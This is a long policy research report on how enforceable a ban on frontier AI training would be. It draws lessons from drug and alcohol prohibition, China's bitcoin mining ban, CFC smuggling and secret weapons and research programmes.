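Prohibition makes drugs much more expensive, but the evidence that tougher enforcement raises prices further is weak. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed the research and found little sign that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure increased prices. They caution that the studies are few and have serious methodological problems.

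Caulkins and Reuter calculate that a cocaine seller's risk of going to prison in the United States was plausibly more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985. Over the same period, the price of cocaine, adjusted for purity and inflation, fell by three quarters. Under the break-even formula, the higher risk should have raised the price if everything else stayed the same.

Other things did change. Smugglers found better routes, the market expanded during the 1980s, and dealing may later have become less violent, which would have reduced the compensation sellers demanded. *Limited Rationality and the Limits of Supply Reduction* (2003) considers another explanation, that dealers may not respond to risk as the theory assumes. Caulkins and Reuter add that people who are slow to notice a new risk, or who give less weight to a distant prison term, may take years to leave the trade. They also cite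 an estimate that cocaine prices would have fallen even further without tougher enforcement. The American experience therefore does not prove that enforcement had no effect, but it is a reason not to expect prices to rise in proportion to arrests.

Sudden disruptions have sometimes raised drug prices sharply. In Australia, the price of a pure gram of heroin tripled from $750 in 2000 to $2,250 in 2001, and in 2003 it was still twice its 2000 level. Some observers credit the police with breaking up a major smuggling organisation, though others dispute this. A cocaine shortage in the United States raised prices by only 24 percent between 1989 and 1990. Most disruptions end within a year or two, as suppliers replace what they have lost or find new methods.

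Small markets may be easier to suppress. If a market grows tenfold while the police force grows fivefold, the risk for each sale halves. In a small market, buyers and sellers also have more trouble finding each other, and arresting one supplier does more damage. Caulkins and Reuter cite an account that the supply of LSD dried up around 2001 after the authorities imprisoned a few key producers. They know of no democracy that has achieved anything similar with an established mass market.

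This is fairly encouraging for supporters of an AI ban, because very few people can supply or use 10,000 advanced chips. It also suggests that a government should enforce the rules strictly from the start, before smugglers gain contacts and experience. But there is little evidence, because when enforcement prevents a market from forming, researchers have no prices or sales to study.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

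The deterrence models don't fit a state that runs its own covert project, because they assume that the offender wants a profit and that someone else does the punishing. A state will not fine itself or imprison engineers for obeying orders, and nobody will seize its chips inside its borders. Other countries can still intercept its imports, which raises the price it pays. They can also threaten sanctions, but sanctions on a whole country don't increase with each chip. Sanctions may persuade a government to abandon the project, but a government that has decided to accept them has no reason to keep the project small.

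The models also measure success by the total quantity sold, which is a poor guide if a single reckless project could cause a catastrophe. Suppose ten groups each start a secret project, and the authorities have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one independently. On average they stop nine of the ten, which would be an extraordinary achievement in drug enforcement, but there is still a 65 percent chance that at least one project survives.

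Another difference is that a gram of cocaine is useful on its own, whereas a frontier developer has to bring thousands of chips together. This gives the authorities an advantage that the break-even formula leaves out, because a project could lose its whole cluster if they intercept one delivery. If a project needs ten deliveries, and each has a 10 percent chance of leading investigators to the site, the project has only a 35 percent chance of receiving them all undiscovered.

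Scarcity can also stop a large project without raising prices. Caulkins and Reuter note that making drugs harder to find discourages buyers without giving dealers more money for each gram. A developer who cannot find a supplier for 10,000 compatible chips may have to give up, no matter how much money is available.

But chips last for years, whereas drug users have to keep buying. If enforcement reduces a project's deliveries by 12 percent, a cluster that would have taken four years to assemble takes about four and a half. The developer can then keep using it without buying from smugglers again. A state or company that stockpiled enough chips before the ban would not need the illegal market, so higher prices there would not stop it.

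## What happened when governments banned goods and computing that people wanted?

Drugs are the best-studied illegal market, but three other bans resemble a ban on frontier AI more closely in some respects. The United States prohibited alcohol in 1920, closing a large legal industry. In 2021, China banned cryptocurrency mining, which needs huge numbers of specialised machines and a great deal of electricity. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, ended most production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, first in rich countries and then everywhere.

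### Alcohol in the United States, 1920–1933

From January 1920, the Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibited making, selling and transporting alcoholic drink, though drinking stayed legal and doctors could still prescribe alcohol. The Twenty-first Amendment repealed the ban in December 1933.

Nobody kept sales records for the illegal alcohol trade during Prohibition, so economists estimate how much Americans drank from the effects of drinking. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel (1991) used deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness, and admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis. They estimated that consumption fell at first to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60 to 70 percent of that level within several years. It barely changed immediately after repeal and returned to its pre-Prohibition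 level about a decade later.

Later estimates of Prohibition's effect are mostly smaller, because drinking was already falling before 1920. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, conclude that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20 percent, after allowing for taxes, income, age and the persistence of the disease. Several historians had credited the ban with halving these deaths, because the death rate averaged 7.3 per 100,000 people during Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years between 1900 and 1997. But Dills and Miron point out that the rate began to decline in 1908, dropped quickly after 1916 and had almost reached its low point by 1919. Some of the steepest declines were in New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, which had no state ban. Their individual estimates range from a 31 percent reduction to a 21 percent increase, so even the 10 to 20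 percent figure is fairly uncertain.

The estimate of 10 to 20 percent also leaves out any effect of earlier restrictions. Congress closed the distilleries in 1917 and the breweries in 1918. Dills and Miron doubt that these closures explain much of the decline before 1920, but they can't rule it out. If the closures did matter, the estimate understates the effect of banning alcohol production.

Drunkenness arrests respond to changes in drinking faster than liver disease does. Dills, Jacobson and Miron, in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, used police figures from hundreds of cities, collected by one organisation that supported Prohibition and another that opposed it. The ban reduced these arrests by roughly 20 to 30 percent in 1920–22 and had almost no effect on them by 1923–25. But arrests also depend on how strict the police are, which may have changed after 1920.

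Researchers who looked at other outcomes have found larger benefits. In *Did Early Twentieth‐Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, Law and Marks (2020) found that the state prohibition laws of 1900 to 1920 significantly reduced deaths, after correcting for when enforcement began and for counties that were already dry. Dills and Miron, by contrast, had found that state laws had little effect on cirrhosis. VoxEU's *Legalise it* attributes 4,493 additional infant deaths a year to the repeal of the national ban. Some of the harm reached counties that stayed dry, because their residents could buy alcohol across the county line.

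By the usual account, alcohol prices rose by about 500 percent. Dills and Miron calculate that an increase of that size should have reduced cirrhosis to almost nothing, but it did not fall that far. One explanation is that heavy drinkers hardly respond to price. Another is that the increase was much smaller than people thought. General prices rose by about 75 percent over the same period, so a 500 percent rise would have been about 240 percent after inflation, and some drinks may even have become cheaper. Bootleggers paid no alcohol taxes and ignored costly regulations, which offset part of the cost of hiding. The break-even price in the previous section leaves out these savings. An unlicensed AI developer would save money in similar ways, since it would not pay for safety tests, audits or licence fees.

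The ban also changed what people drank. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes prohibitions, the price of beer rose by more than 700 percent and the price of spirits by 270 percent. Beer became about twice as expensive relative to spirits because a bootlegger's main cost was avoiding detection, and a truckload of beer contains far less alcohol than a truckload of whiskey. Americans had spent roughly equal amounts on beer and spirits before the ban, but almost everything the illegal industry produced was spirits or fortified wine. Deaths from poisoned liquor also rose, from 1,064 in 1920 to 4,154 in 1925.

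Hidden AI developers would have a similar reason to prefer methods that give the most capability per chip, such as altering an open-weight model or training on another model's outputs. A limit on compute may therefore push illegal work towards methods that the limit does not capture well. The comparison is much weaker on the supply side, because people could make alcohol at home with sugar, yeast and some tubing but cannot make advanced chips there.

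### Bitcoin mining in China since 2021

Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running specialised machines that guess the answers to mathematical puzzles. The machines can't train AI models, but a mining site and an AI data centre both need thousands of chips, cooling and cheap power. The network's total guessing speed, called its hashrate, is public and hard to fake because it is calculated from how quickly miners solve the puzzles. Researchers measure it in exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second, or EH/s.

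The Chinese government banned bitcoin mining in mid-2021, citing threats to financial stability and energy conservation, according to GulfBase (2025). China was then the world's largest mining country. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) shows that its share fell from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, before the restrictions began. Comparing today's share with the 2019 peak therefore overstates the ban's effect.

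| Date | China's estimated share of world hashrate | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July–August 2021 | Close to zero | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
| First quarter 2026 | 11.7% | Hashrate Index |
| Third quarter 2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

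The fall to zero and the sudden return are partly an illusion. Cambridge researchers located miners by the internet addresses they used to connect to mining pools, which are groups that combine their machines and share the income. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that the participating pools covered only 32 to 38 percent of world hashrate, and that miners can disguise their addresses by connecting through a server elsewhere. In August 2021, Ireland and Germany together appeared to have more than 9 percent of world mining, but Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, found little or no evidence of mining growth in either country.

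China's reported hashrate then jumped from zero to 30 EH/s within a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) calls such a fast recovery unlikely, since finding or building that many hidden sites takes time. A better explanation is that many miners never stopped, but sent their traffic through foreign servers just after the ban and returned to Chinese ones when they felt safer. Miners lose some income to the delay when they use distant servers, so they had a reason to switch back.

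Still, a large part of the shutdown was real, because the world total fell too. It dropped by 38 percent in June 2021, roughly China's share before the ban, and Rauchs took this as a sign that Chinese miners had all stopped at the same time. The drop is also consistent with some carrying on. If China still had 46 percent of the network and nothing changed elsewhere, a 38 percent fall would leave about a sixth of its machines running. This estimate is rough because mining in the United States was growing at the time.

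China's ban on Bitcoin mining had little effect on total mining worldwide after six months. The network's computing power fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, had almost recovered by late December and reached a record 248 EH/s in February 2022. Between April and August 2021, the American share rose from 16.8 to 35.4 percent, Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 percent and Russia's from 6.8 to 11 percent. Not all of that growth came from relocated Chinese equipment, and some of the gains did not last. After repeated power cuts, Kazakhstan's government raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones. The country's share had fallen to 13.2 percent by January 2022, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was no longer among the ten largest mining countries.

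Underground cryptocurrency miners in China used off-grid electricity and spread their machines over many small sites. Provincial officials looked for unusual power consumption and network connections to mining pools, and found some of the machines in public institutions. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) cites several people in the mining supply chain who described new shipments to Xinjiang, a large western region with cheap energy. GulfBase also reports that a data-centre building boom in some energy-rich provinces helped mining revive.

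The recent estimates come from a mining-services company and are not directly comparable with Cambridge's. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) weights and combines data on mining pools, trade in mining machines and use of particular control software. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's hashrate at about 145 EH/s in the last quarter of 2025. In December, shutdowns in Xinjiang took about 400,000 machines offline. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) put the country's hashrate at 125 EH/s after those shutdowns, down 14 percent in a quarter but still up 14 percent on the year.

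By the third quarter of 2026, China's hashrate had fallen to about 115 EH/s. That quarter's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) attributes the loss to continuing enforcement in Xinjiang. But the bitcoin price had halved since October 2025, and miners everywhere were switching off old machines. Between the first and third quarters, China's hashrate fell by 8 percent and the world's by 12 percent, so China's share rose. This later decline could be mostly economic, but the December shutdowns are good evidence that a determined campaign can remove a lot of hidden computing quickly.

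China's mining can also grow while its share of the world total falls. The global Bitcoin network ran at about 149 EH/s in January 2021, and China's miners alone now run at about three quarters of that rate. Much of the increase comes from better machines. A hidden AI sector would benefit from better chips in the same way, if it could get them.

Recent mining machines use about 20 to 35 joules per trillion guesses, so 115 EH/s requires between 2 and 4 gigawatts of electricity. By comparison, a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about a tenth of a gigawatt. If the estimates are even roughly right, computing that draws gigawatts has survived in one country for five years despite a government ban and extensive surveillance.

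Miners have two advantages that a frontier developer would lack. Each mining machine works alone and needs only a slow internet connection, so an owner can divide 10,000 of them among 100 sites and lose little. Training one model on chips scattered like that is much harder, though methods are improving. Miners also sell a uniform product to an anonymous worldwide market and get paid almost immediately, while a training run earns nothing until the model is finished. On the other hand, Chinese miners who wanted to obey the law could move their machines to another country and keep mining. Under an international AI ban, developers could do that only if they found a country willing to host them.

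A government may also exempt itself from its own ban. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet its estimated hashrate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s between March and June. Philpot quotes an analyst who believes the state runs most of the country's mining, using power the national grid can't deliver to consumers. The police pursue private miners who draw from the residential supply.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol

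Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. World production was about a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s. Under the Montreal Protocol and its amendments, rich countries had to stop producing CFCs by the start of 1996, apart from small exemptions, and developing countries had to stop by 2010.

Smugglers exploited the gap between the two deadlines. Factories in developing countries could still make CFCs legally, and millions of Americans owned cars with air conditioners that used them. Refilling one with smuggled gas was often cheaper than converting it to a substitute, and a US tax on CFCs increased the smugglers' margin. Smugglers passed off many shipments as recycled gas, which was still legal to trade and is chemically identical to new gas. The UN Environment Programme's *Vital Ozone Graphics* reports that by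 1996 illegal trade made up as much as 12 to 20 percent of world trade in ozone-depleting substances. It also cites a 2006 estimate of 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes of smuggled CFCs a year, worth $25 million to $60 million.

Those figures are educated guesses, like most estimates of smuggling. Unlike bootlegging, the trade had a natural limit, because old cars and refrigerators eventually wore out and new ones used other chemicals.

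The later violation was more serious because it involved new production after the worldwide deadline. CFC-11, which makes foam expand, leaks from old buildings and appliances for decades, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly. Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that its concentration in the air fell about half as fast after 2012 as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, and concluded that somebody was probably making the chemical again.

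Researchers took another year to locate the source. Stations in South Korea and Japan recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind came from certain directions, and researchers used weather models to trace the air back to its origin. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby and colleagues attributed about 7,000 tonnes of the increase in annual emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The stations could not observe most of the rest of the world, so the origin of the remainder is uncertain. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile approached Chinese foam companies directly, and reported in *Blowing It* (2018) that 18 companies in ten provinces had confirmed using CFC-11.

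The Chinese authorities then inspected factories and destroyed illegal production equipment. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park and colleagues, 2021) found that by 2019 the region's CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to their pre-2013 level of about 5,000 tonnes a year. World emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019.

The extra 13,000 tonnes a year were only a few percent of CFC-11 emissions at their peak in the late 1980s. The illegal factories must have made more than that, because foam holds most of the gas for years before releasing it. Even so, illegal production was far smaller than the legal industry had been, and after scientists found it, publicity and inspections stopped most of it fairly quickly.

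Finding it took about five years from the start of the increase, and identifying the provinces took six. The delay was a setback for the ozone layer but not a disaster, because the damage depends on the total quantity released. A hidden AI developer could finish several training runs in that time. A training run also would not release a distinctive substance that a station in another country could measure, so inspectors would need other evidence.

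### What made some bans easier to enforce

| | Alcohol | Chinese mining | CFCs | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Tens of millions of drinkers | Worldwide market for coins | Firms wanting a cheap chemical | Governments and firms expecting very large gains |
| Suppliers | Anyone, including households | Many miners, few machine makers | Relatively few chemical factories | Few developers, very few chip makers |
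| Visibility | Low for private production | High power use, easily divided among sites | Traces in the air worldwide | Large clusters visible, their purpose less so |
| Substitutes | Poor for committed drinkers | Lawful mining abroad | Good, at modest extra cost | Older or licensed models, but not for anyone seeking a lead |
| Political will | Divided and declining | Strong nationally, uneven locally | Broad, with trade rules and aid | Untested |

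Demand for frontier training is very different from demand for CFCs. A foam maker that gives up CFC-11 loses some profit but can still make foam, while a government that gives up frontier AI may believe it is conceding a military advantage. The closest comparison may be the most committed drinkers, who barely responded to price, although the buyers of frontier training have billions of dollars.

An AI ban looks most enforceable on the supply side. The Montreal Protocol restricted a limited number of chemical plants instead of hundreds of millions of refrigerator owners, and an AI treaty could similarly focus on the makers of chips and chip-making machines. After China banned cryptocurrency mining, miners there could keep buying machines because manufacturers still sold them legally to the rest of the world. Supply was hardest to control under Prohibition, because even with every brewery closed,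 people could still buy the ingredients at grocery shops.

Lawful substitutes would satisfy most ordinary businesses, which already switch to cheaper models when they can. But a laboratory that wants to be first has no lawful substitute, just as lemonade was no substitute for drinkers who wanted whiskey.

Political will is hard to judge before a ban begins. Prohibition lost public support, and many local police forces had little interest in enforcing it. In China, a provincial official who permits cryptocurrency mining may gain revenue from surplus electricity, even if Beijing disapproves. The Montreal Protocol handled conflicting interests better than either of these bans. It limited trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, and rich members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones convert their factories. Cheap substitutes made this bargain far easier to reach than one on AI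 would be.

### Do bans ever work?

The Cato Institute concludes from the 1920s that "prohibition of mutually beneficial exchanges is doomed to failure". Many people share this view, and parts of it are well supported. Federal spending on enforcement tripled during the decade while drinking recovered, organised criminals grew rich, and liquor became more dangerous. Someone could reasonably decide that a modest reduction in drinking was not worth these consequences.

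But the data don't support the common claim that bans fail to reduce the banned activity. Cato's own account cites an estimate that Americans bought about 20 percent less alcohol in the late 1920s than before the First World War. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, allows that the ban may have increased drinking, though most estimates point to at least a temporary fall. Cryptocurrency mining in China dropped sharply in 2021 and has never regained its former share. Legal CFC production almost disappeared, and the illegal production that replaced some of it was small by comparison.

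The Montreal Protocol doesn't prove that an AI treaty would work, because manufacturers had affordable substitutes for CFCs and no country thought that making more CFCs would help it win a war.

Which figures are relevant also depends on how long a ban has to last. Prohibition had its largest effect in the first two or three years, before bootleggers had built up their businesses, so a government that wanted only a short pause in AI development might do better than Prohibition's full record suggests. CFC smuggling was worst around the first deadline and shrank as the old equipment wore out. Demand for frontier AI shows no sign of falling, so a long ban on it would be more like Prohibition.

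## How often have states and scientists hidden forbidden research?

Bootleggers and CFC smugglers needed customers, and a customer could lead the police to them. A government that trains a forbidden AI model in secret might sell nothing for years, so hidden weapons programmes are a closer precedent. Experiments that scientists have run against their profession's rules are another, on a much smaller scale.

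### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

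The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its existing bioweapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the new work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines and veterinary products. The programme employed about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians at 40 to 50 sites, according to *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025). In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar five-year plan for the programme.

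The staff figures depend heavily on Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992. Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, told Congress the total was over 60,000, while Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* attributes a figure of about 70,000 to him. He also had a financial interest in the subject, having won about $28 million in federal grants and contracts for himself or for organisations that hired him, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). American officials thought he exaggerated how much the factories made. But Western visitors were later astonished by the production capacity they found, and GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), from the audit office of the US Congress, describes the programme as the largest in the world. The staff probably numbered in the tens of thousands.

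The programme stayed secret despite its size because few of the people in it knew all of it. Most new scientists thought they had taken ordinary research jobs. At the second level of clearance, officials told them the work was purely defensive. They learned that it was meant for attack only at the third level. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, adds that the programme was classified more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal.

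Western governments had clues for years. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but by March 1980 an American intelligence assessment included accounts from four Soviet informants that contradicted this. During the 1980s, analysts identified at least seven military sites, but the CIA's chief of arms control said these estimates "never had a whole lot ...".

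Much better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. If it employed an average of 30,000 people in the 18 years after its expansion began, they worked more than half a million person-years before one senior insider defected to the West.

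A large staff, then, does not guarantee an early whistleblower. Soviet scientists could not safely resign and had no independent newspaper to talk to. Researchers at an American AI company can safely resign and talk to reporters, so a secret of this size would be much harder to keep there.

The programme also continued after it was exposed. Between May 1990 and July 1991, British and American leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close it, and Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Before foreign experts visited some of the sites in 1991, the staff memorised cover stories and hid whatever evidence they could move. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992. Three military laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg testified in 2014, and the treaty still has no inspections.

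Without inspections, the United States also could not easily prove that it had ended its offensive programme in 1969. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the programme was continuing, and an American disinformation campaign supported this lie for a while by sending false messages through a double agent. Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and concluded that these messages did not influence the decision to cheat. Still, fear of a secret American programme helped justify the work to the scientists doing it, and a government running a covert AI project could similarly tell its engineers that a rival had one too.

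### Inspectors in Iraq

Iraq restarted its biological programme in 1983, and it was far smaller, with about 500 people. Israeli and American intelligence agencies began warning about it in the late 1980s but had little idea where most of it was. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hit some of the programme's buildings, missed its main production site at Al Hakam, and destroyed a baby-milk plant that had nothing to do with weapons.

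After the war, United Nations inspectors entered Iraq with far-reaching powers that the defeated country could not easily refuse. Iraq had secretly destroyed its biological weapons and presented Al Hakam as a factory for pesticide and animal feed. Some inspectors realised from the first visit that they were being lied to. Some of their best evidence came from purchase records, which showed that Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria, on the pretext that hospitals needed it. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons agents.

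In 2002 American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake, stating with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active biological programme, larger than the one before 1991. Investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no such programme. The claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories came from a single defector. He was wrong, although Pasechnik had been right, so a government that relies on insiders also needs a way to check what they tell it.

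### Secret nuclear programmes

Researchers have counted attempts to build nuclear weapons more systematically. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, an account of the political scientist Vipin Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb*, counts at least 29 countries that took steps toward nuclear weapons. Of these, 19 specifically tried to develop a bomb and 10 succeeded. Nine of the ten were either large countries that could build weapons on their own timetable or countries protected by a powerful ally.

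Narang calls countries that had neither advantage and relied on secrecy "hiders". They include Iraq, Libya, Syria, Taiwan and South Africa, and only South Africa finished a bomb. It built six in secret and dismantled them before disclosing the program in 1993. One success in five is 20 percent, but the sample is tiny, and some of the failures came close to succeeding. Narang believes Syria was within weeks of completing a reactor when Israeli jets bombed it in 2007.

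*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that international nuclear inspectors originally focused on sites that governments declared, and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments then strengthened the rules, and the strongest version now in wide use has no known major failures. Even under the older system, the countries with undeclared sites were caught or gave up before they had a bomb. South Africa is not an exception, because it dismantled its weapons before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

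Inspectors still depend on national intelligence agencies for tips about undeclared sites. According to the National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), the main problem is "knowing where to look". One researcher calculated for Good Authority, a political science site, that British and American estimates of nuclear proliferation were correct well over 90 percent of the time, although continental European agencies got half of theirs wrong. Miller (2021) found that American assessments became highly accurate in the 1960s, as analysts learned from their earlier mistakes.

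But an agency can be right most of the time and still miss many secret programmes. Suppose it assesses 100 countries, five of which are secretly building a bomb. If it answers "no" every time, it is right in 95 percent of cases but detects none of the five. The share of secret programmes that an agency detects is a more useful figure for anyone planning an AI treaty, but it is much harder to calculate.

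### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, built a network of foreign suppliers to equip his country's uranium enrichment plant. He later used the same contacts to sell nuclear technology for profit. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, his network marketed centrifuges (the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium), centrifuge designs, entire enrichment plants and a weapon design to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

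American agencies had many hints about A. Q. Khan in the 1980s and 1990s but failed to stop him. By 2000 they had penetrated part of his network. In October 2003, authorities intercepted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* describes thousands of components on board, made in a Malaysian factory. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and its disclosures led investigators to other members of the network. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him but kept him under house arrest.

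By then Khan had been exporting for about 16 years, and Laufer (2005) wrote that the full extent of his dealings was unknown. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research organisation, later warned in a study that some equipment was missing and that unknown customers might have copies of the weapon design, as reported in Time's *A New Nuke Black Market for Iran?*. The study also found that some of Khan's associates seemed to have escaped the police and could return to the trade, according to the Independent Institute.

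### How long does discovery take?

The table gives approximate dates for seven well-known cases. "Exposed" means the year outsiders obtained strong evidence, often years after they first became suspicious.

| Activity | Began | Exposed | Main evidence | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli reactor at Dimona | 1958 | 1960 | Foreign intelligence | Under construction |
| Soviet biological weapons expansion | 1971 | 1989 | Senior defector | Weapons available |
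| South African bomb | 1970s | 1993 | Government's own announcement | Six bombs built and dismantled |
| Iraqi biological weapons | 1983 | 1995 | UN inspections | Weapons made, then destroyed |
| Khan's exports | About 1987 | 2003 | Intelligence and a seized cargo | Three countries supplied |
| Syrian reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | Foreign intelligence | Nearly complete |
| He Jiankui's gene-edited babies | 2016 | 2018 | Journalist, then his own announcement | Twins born |

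Discovery took between two and about eighteen years, and early discovery did not always stop the work. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* recounts how the United States struggled to understand Israel's nuclear programme. Israel went on to build nuclear weapons with tacit American support.

These cases can't provide a true detection rate, because researchers can only count the programmes they know about. Suppose outsiders had uncovered nine secret programmes and a tenth government had confessed. The apparent detection rate would be 90 percent, but if five more programmes were still secret, the real rate would be nine in fifteen, or 60 percent. South Africa's bomb programme, the best-known success in hiding one, became public only because the government chose to announce it.

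The same bias makes discovery look faster than it is. A programme that began in 2010 and is still secret would raise the average time to discovery, but nobody can add it to the table. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 sensitive nuclear plants built between 1939 and 2012 and marks those that may have been built in secret, but it also omits any plant that nobody has found.

The bias is probably small for finished nuclear arsenals, because sensors around the world detect test explosions, and a government that wants to deter its enemies has to let them know it has a bomb. The bias could be much larger for small biological programmes, or for a single experiment in a private laboratory.

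### Gene-edited babies, human cloning and dangerous viruses

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, altered human embryos with the gene-editing tool CRISPR to try to make children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born in autumn 2018, and a third child followed in 2019. Chinese rules had forbidden using such embryos for reproduction since 2003. Official investigators found that He had organised the project from June 2016, raised the money himself and forged an ethics approval.

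He Jiankui's gene-editing trial became public in November 2018, when a journalist found documents about it in an online register. He Jiankui then announced the births. He had already prepared videos for the public and submitted a paper to a journal, since he wanted credit for being first. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans and some had advised him against them, but none had spoken out publicly. Other scientists condemned him almost immediately after the announcement, but by then the babies had been born.

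In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court convicted them of practising medicine illegally, because the 2003 rules carried no criminal penalty. China later made it a specific crime to implant gene-edited or cloned human embryos. By the end of 2025, no other scientist was known to have repeated He's experiment, although several had expressed interest in editing embryos.

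Human reproductive cloning has an even shorter record. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned cloning people, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement, claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby, but neither Clonaid nor anyone else has provided proof of one.

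Bans are not the only thing that has discouraged human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few doctors would risk such a procedure on women and children even if it were legal. Most people who want a baby also have better options. The United States never passed a federal ban on reproductive cloning, yet no proven case has come from there. Frontier AI, by contrast, already works, and governments and companies want more of it.

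The American pause on certain virus research is a better test of whether restrictions move scientific work abroad. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious. The pause initially halted 21 projects, and officials later exempted ten. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals. The pause applied only to federal money, so a scientist with private funding could lawfully continue.

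An American grant began supporting some coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China several months before the pause, though critics often cite the institute's research as work that moved because of it. US officials let the grant-funded work continue after deciding that the experiments fell outside the restrictions, a decision some scientists strongly dispute. If those scientists are right, this was lax enforcement rather than relocation, since the work was already in Wuhan. Other countries also had their own laboratories and reasons to study these viruses. There is little evidence of large-scale relocation, but the pause was short and affected few projects, so we can infer little from it about what a long ban would do.

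### What helped people keep the secret?

State backing made the biggest difference to secrecy. The Soviet government could supply money, buildings and a cover organisation, and it could punish anyone who talked. He Jiankui had to forge a document to get past a hospital's ethics rules, and his own government prosecuted him after the news came out. Khan falls between the two. He had a state laboratory and official status, but he needed private suppliers in several countries, and investigators could follow their shipments.

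The Soviet programme had about 130 times as many people as Iraq's and stayed hidden longer. A small staff is easier to keep quiet, other things being equal, but the number of employees matters less than how many of them know the whole plan and can safely leave. Professional norms did not reliably prevent forbidden research either. Many Soviet scientists objected to their work and did it anyway. He Jiankui's foreign contacts were free to speak out, but their private disapproval did not stop him. Norms would probably work better if researchers had an official body to report to and legal protection when they did.

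Investigators can trace a secret programme through the special materials it needs. A centrifuge plant needs thousands of precise parts and a supply of uranium, and even Iraq's biological programme had imports that could be traced. Biological work is otherwise hard to identify, because the same laboratories and fermentation tanks can make vaccines or weapons, and the buildings look ordinary from outside. Inspectors with a right to enter can ask for records and compare them with what they see. Foreign governments had no such right in the Soviet Union, and they spent most of the 1980s arguing over whether their suspicions about it were correct.

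### Which precedent fits AI?

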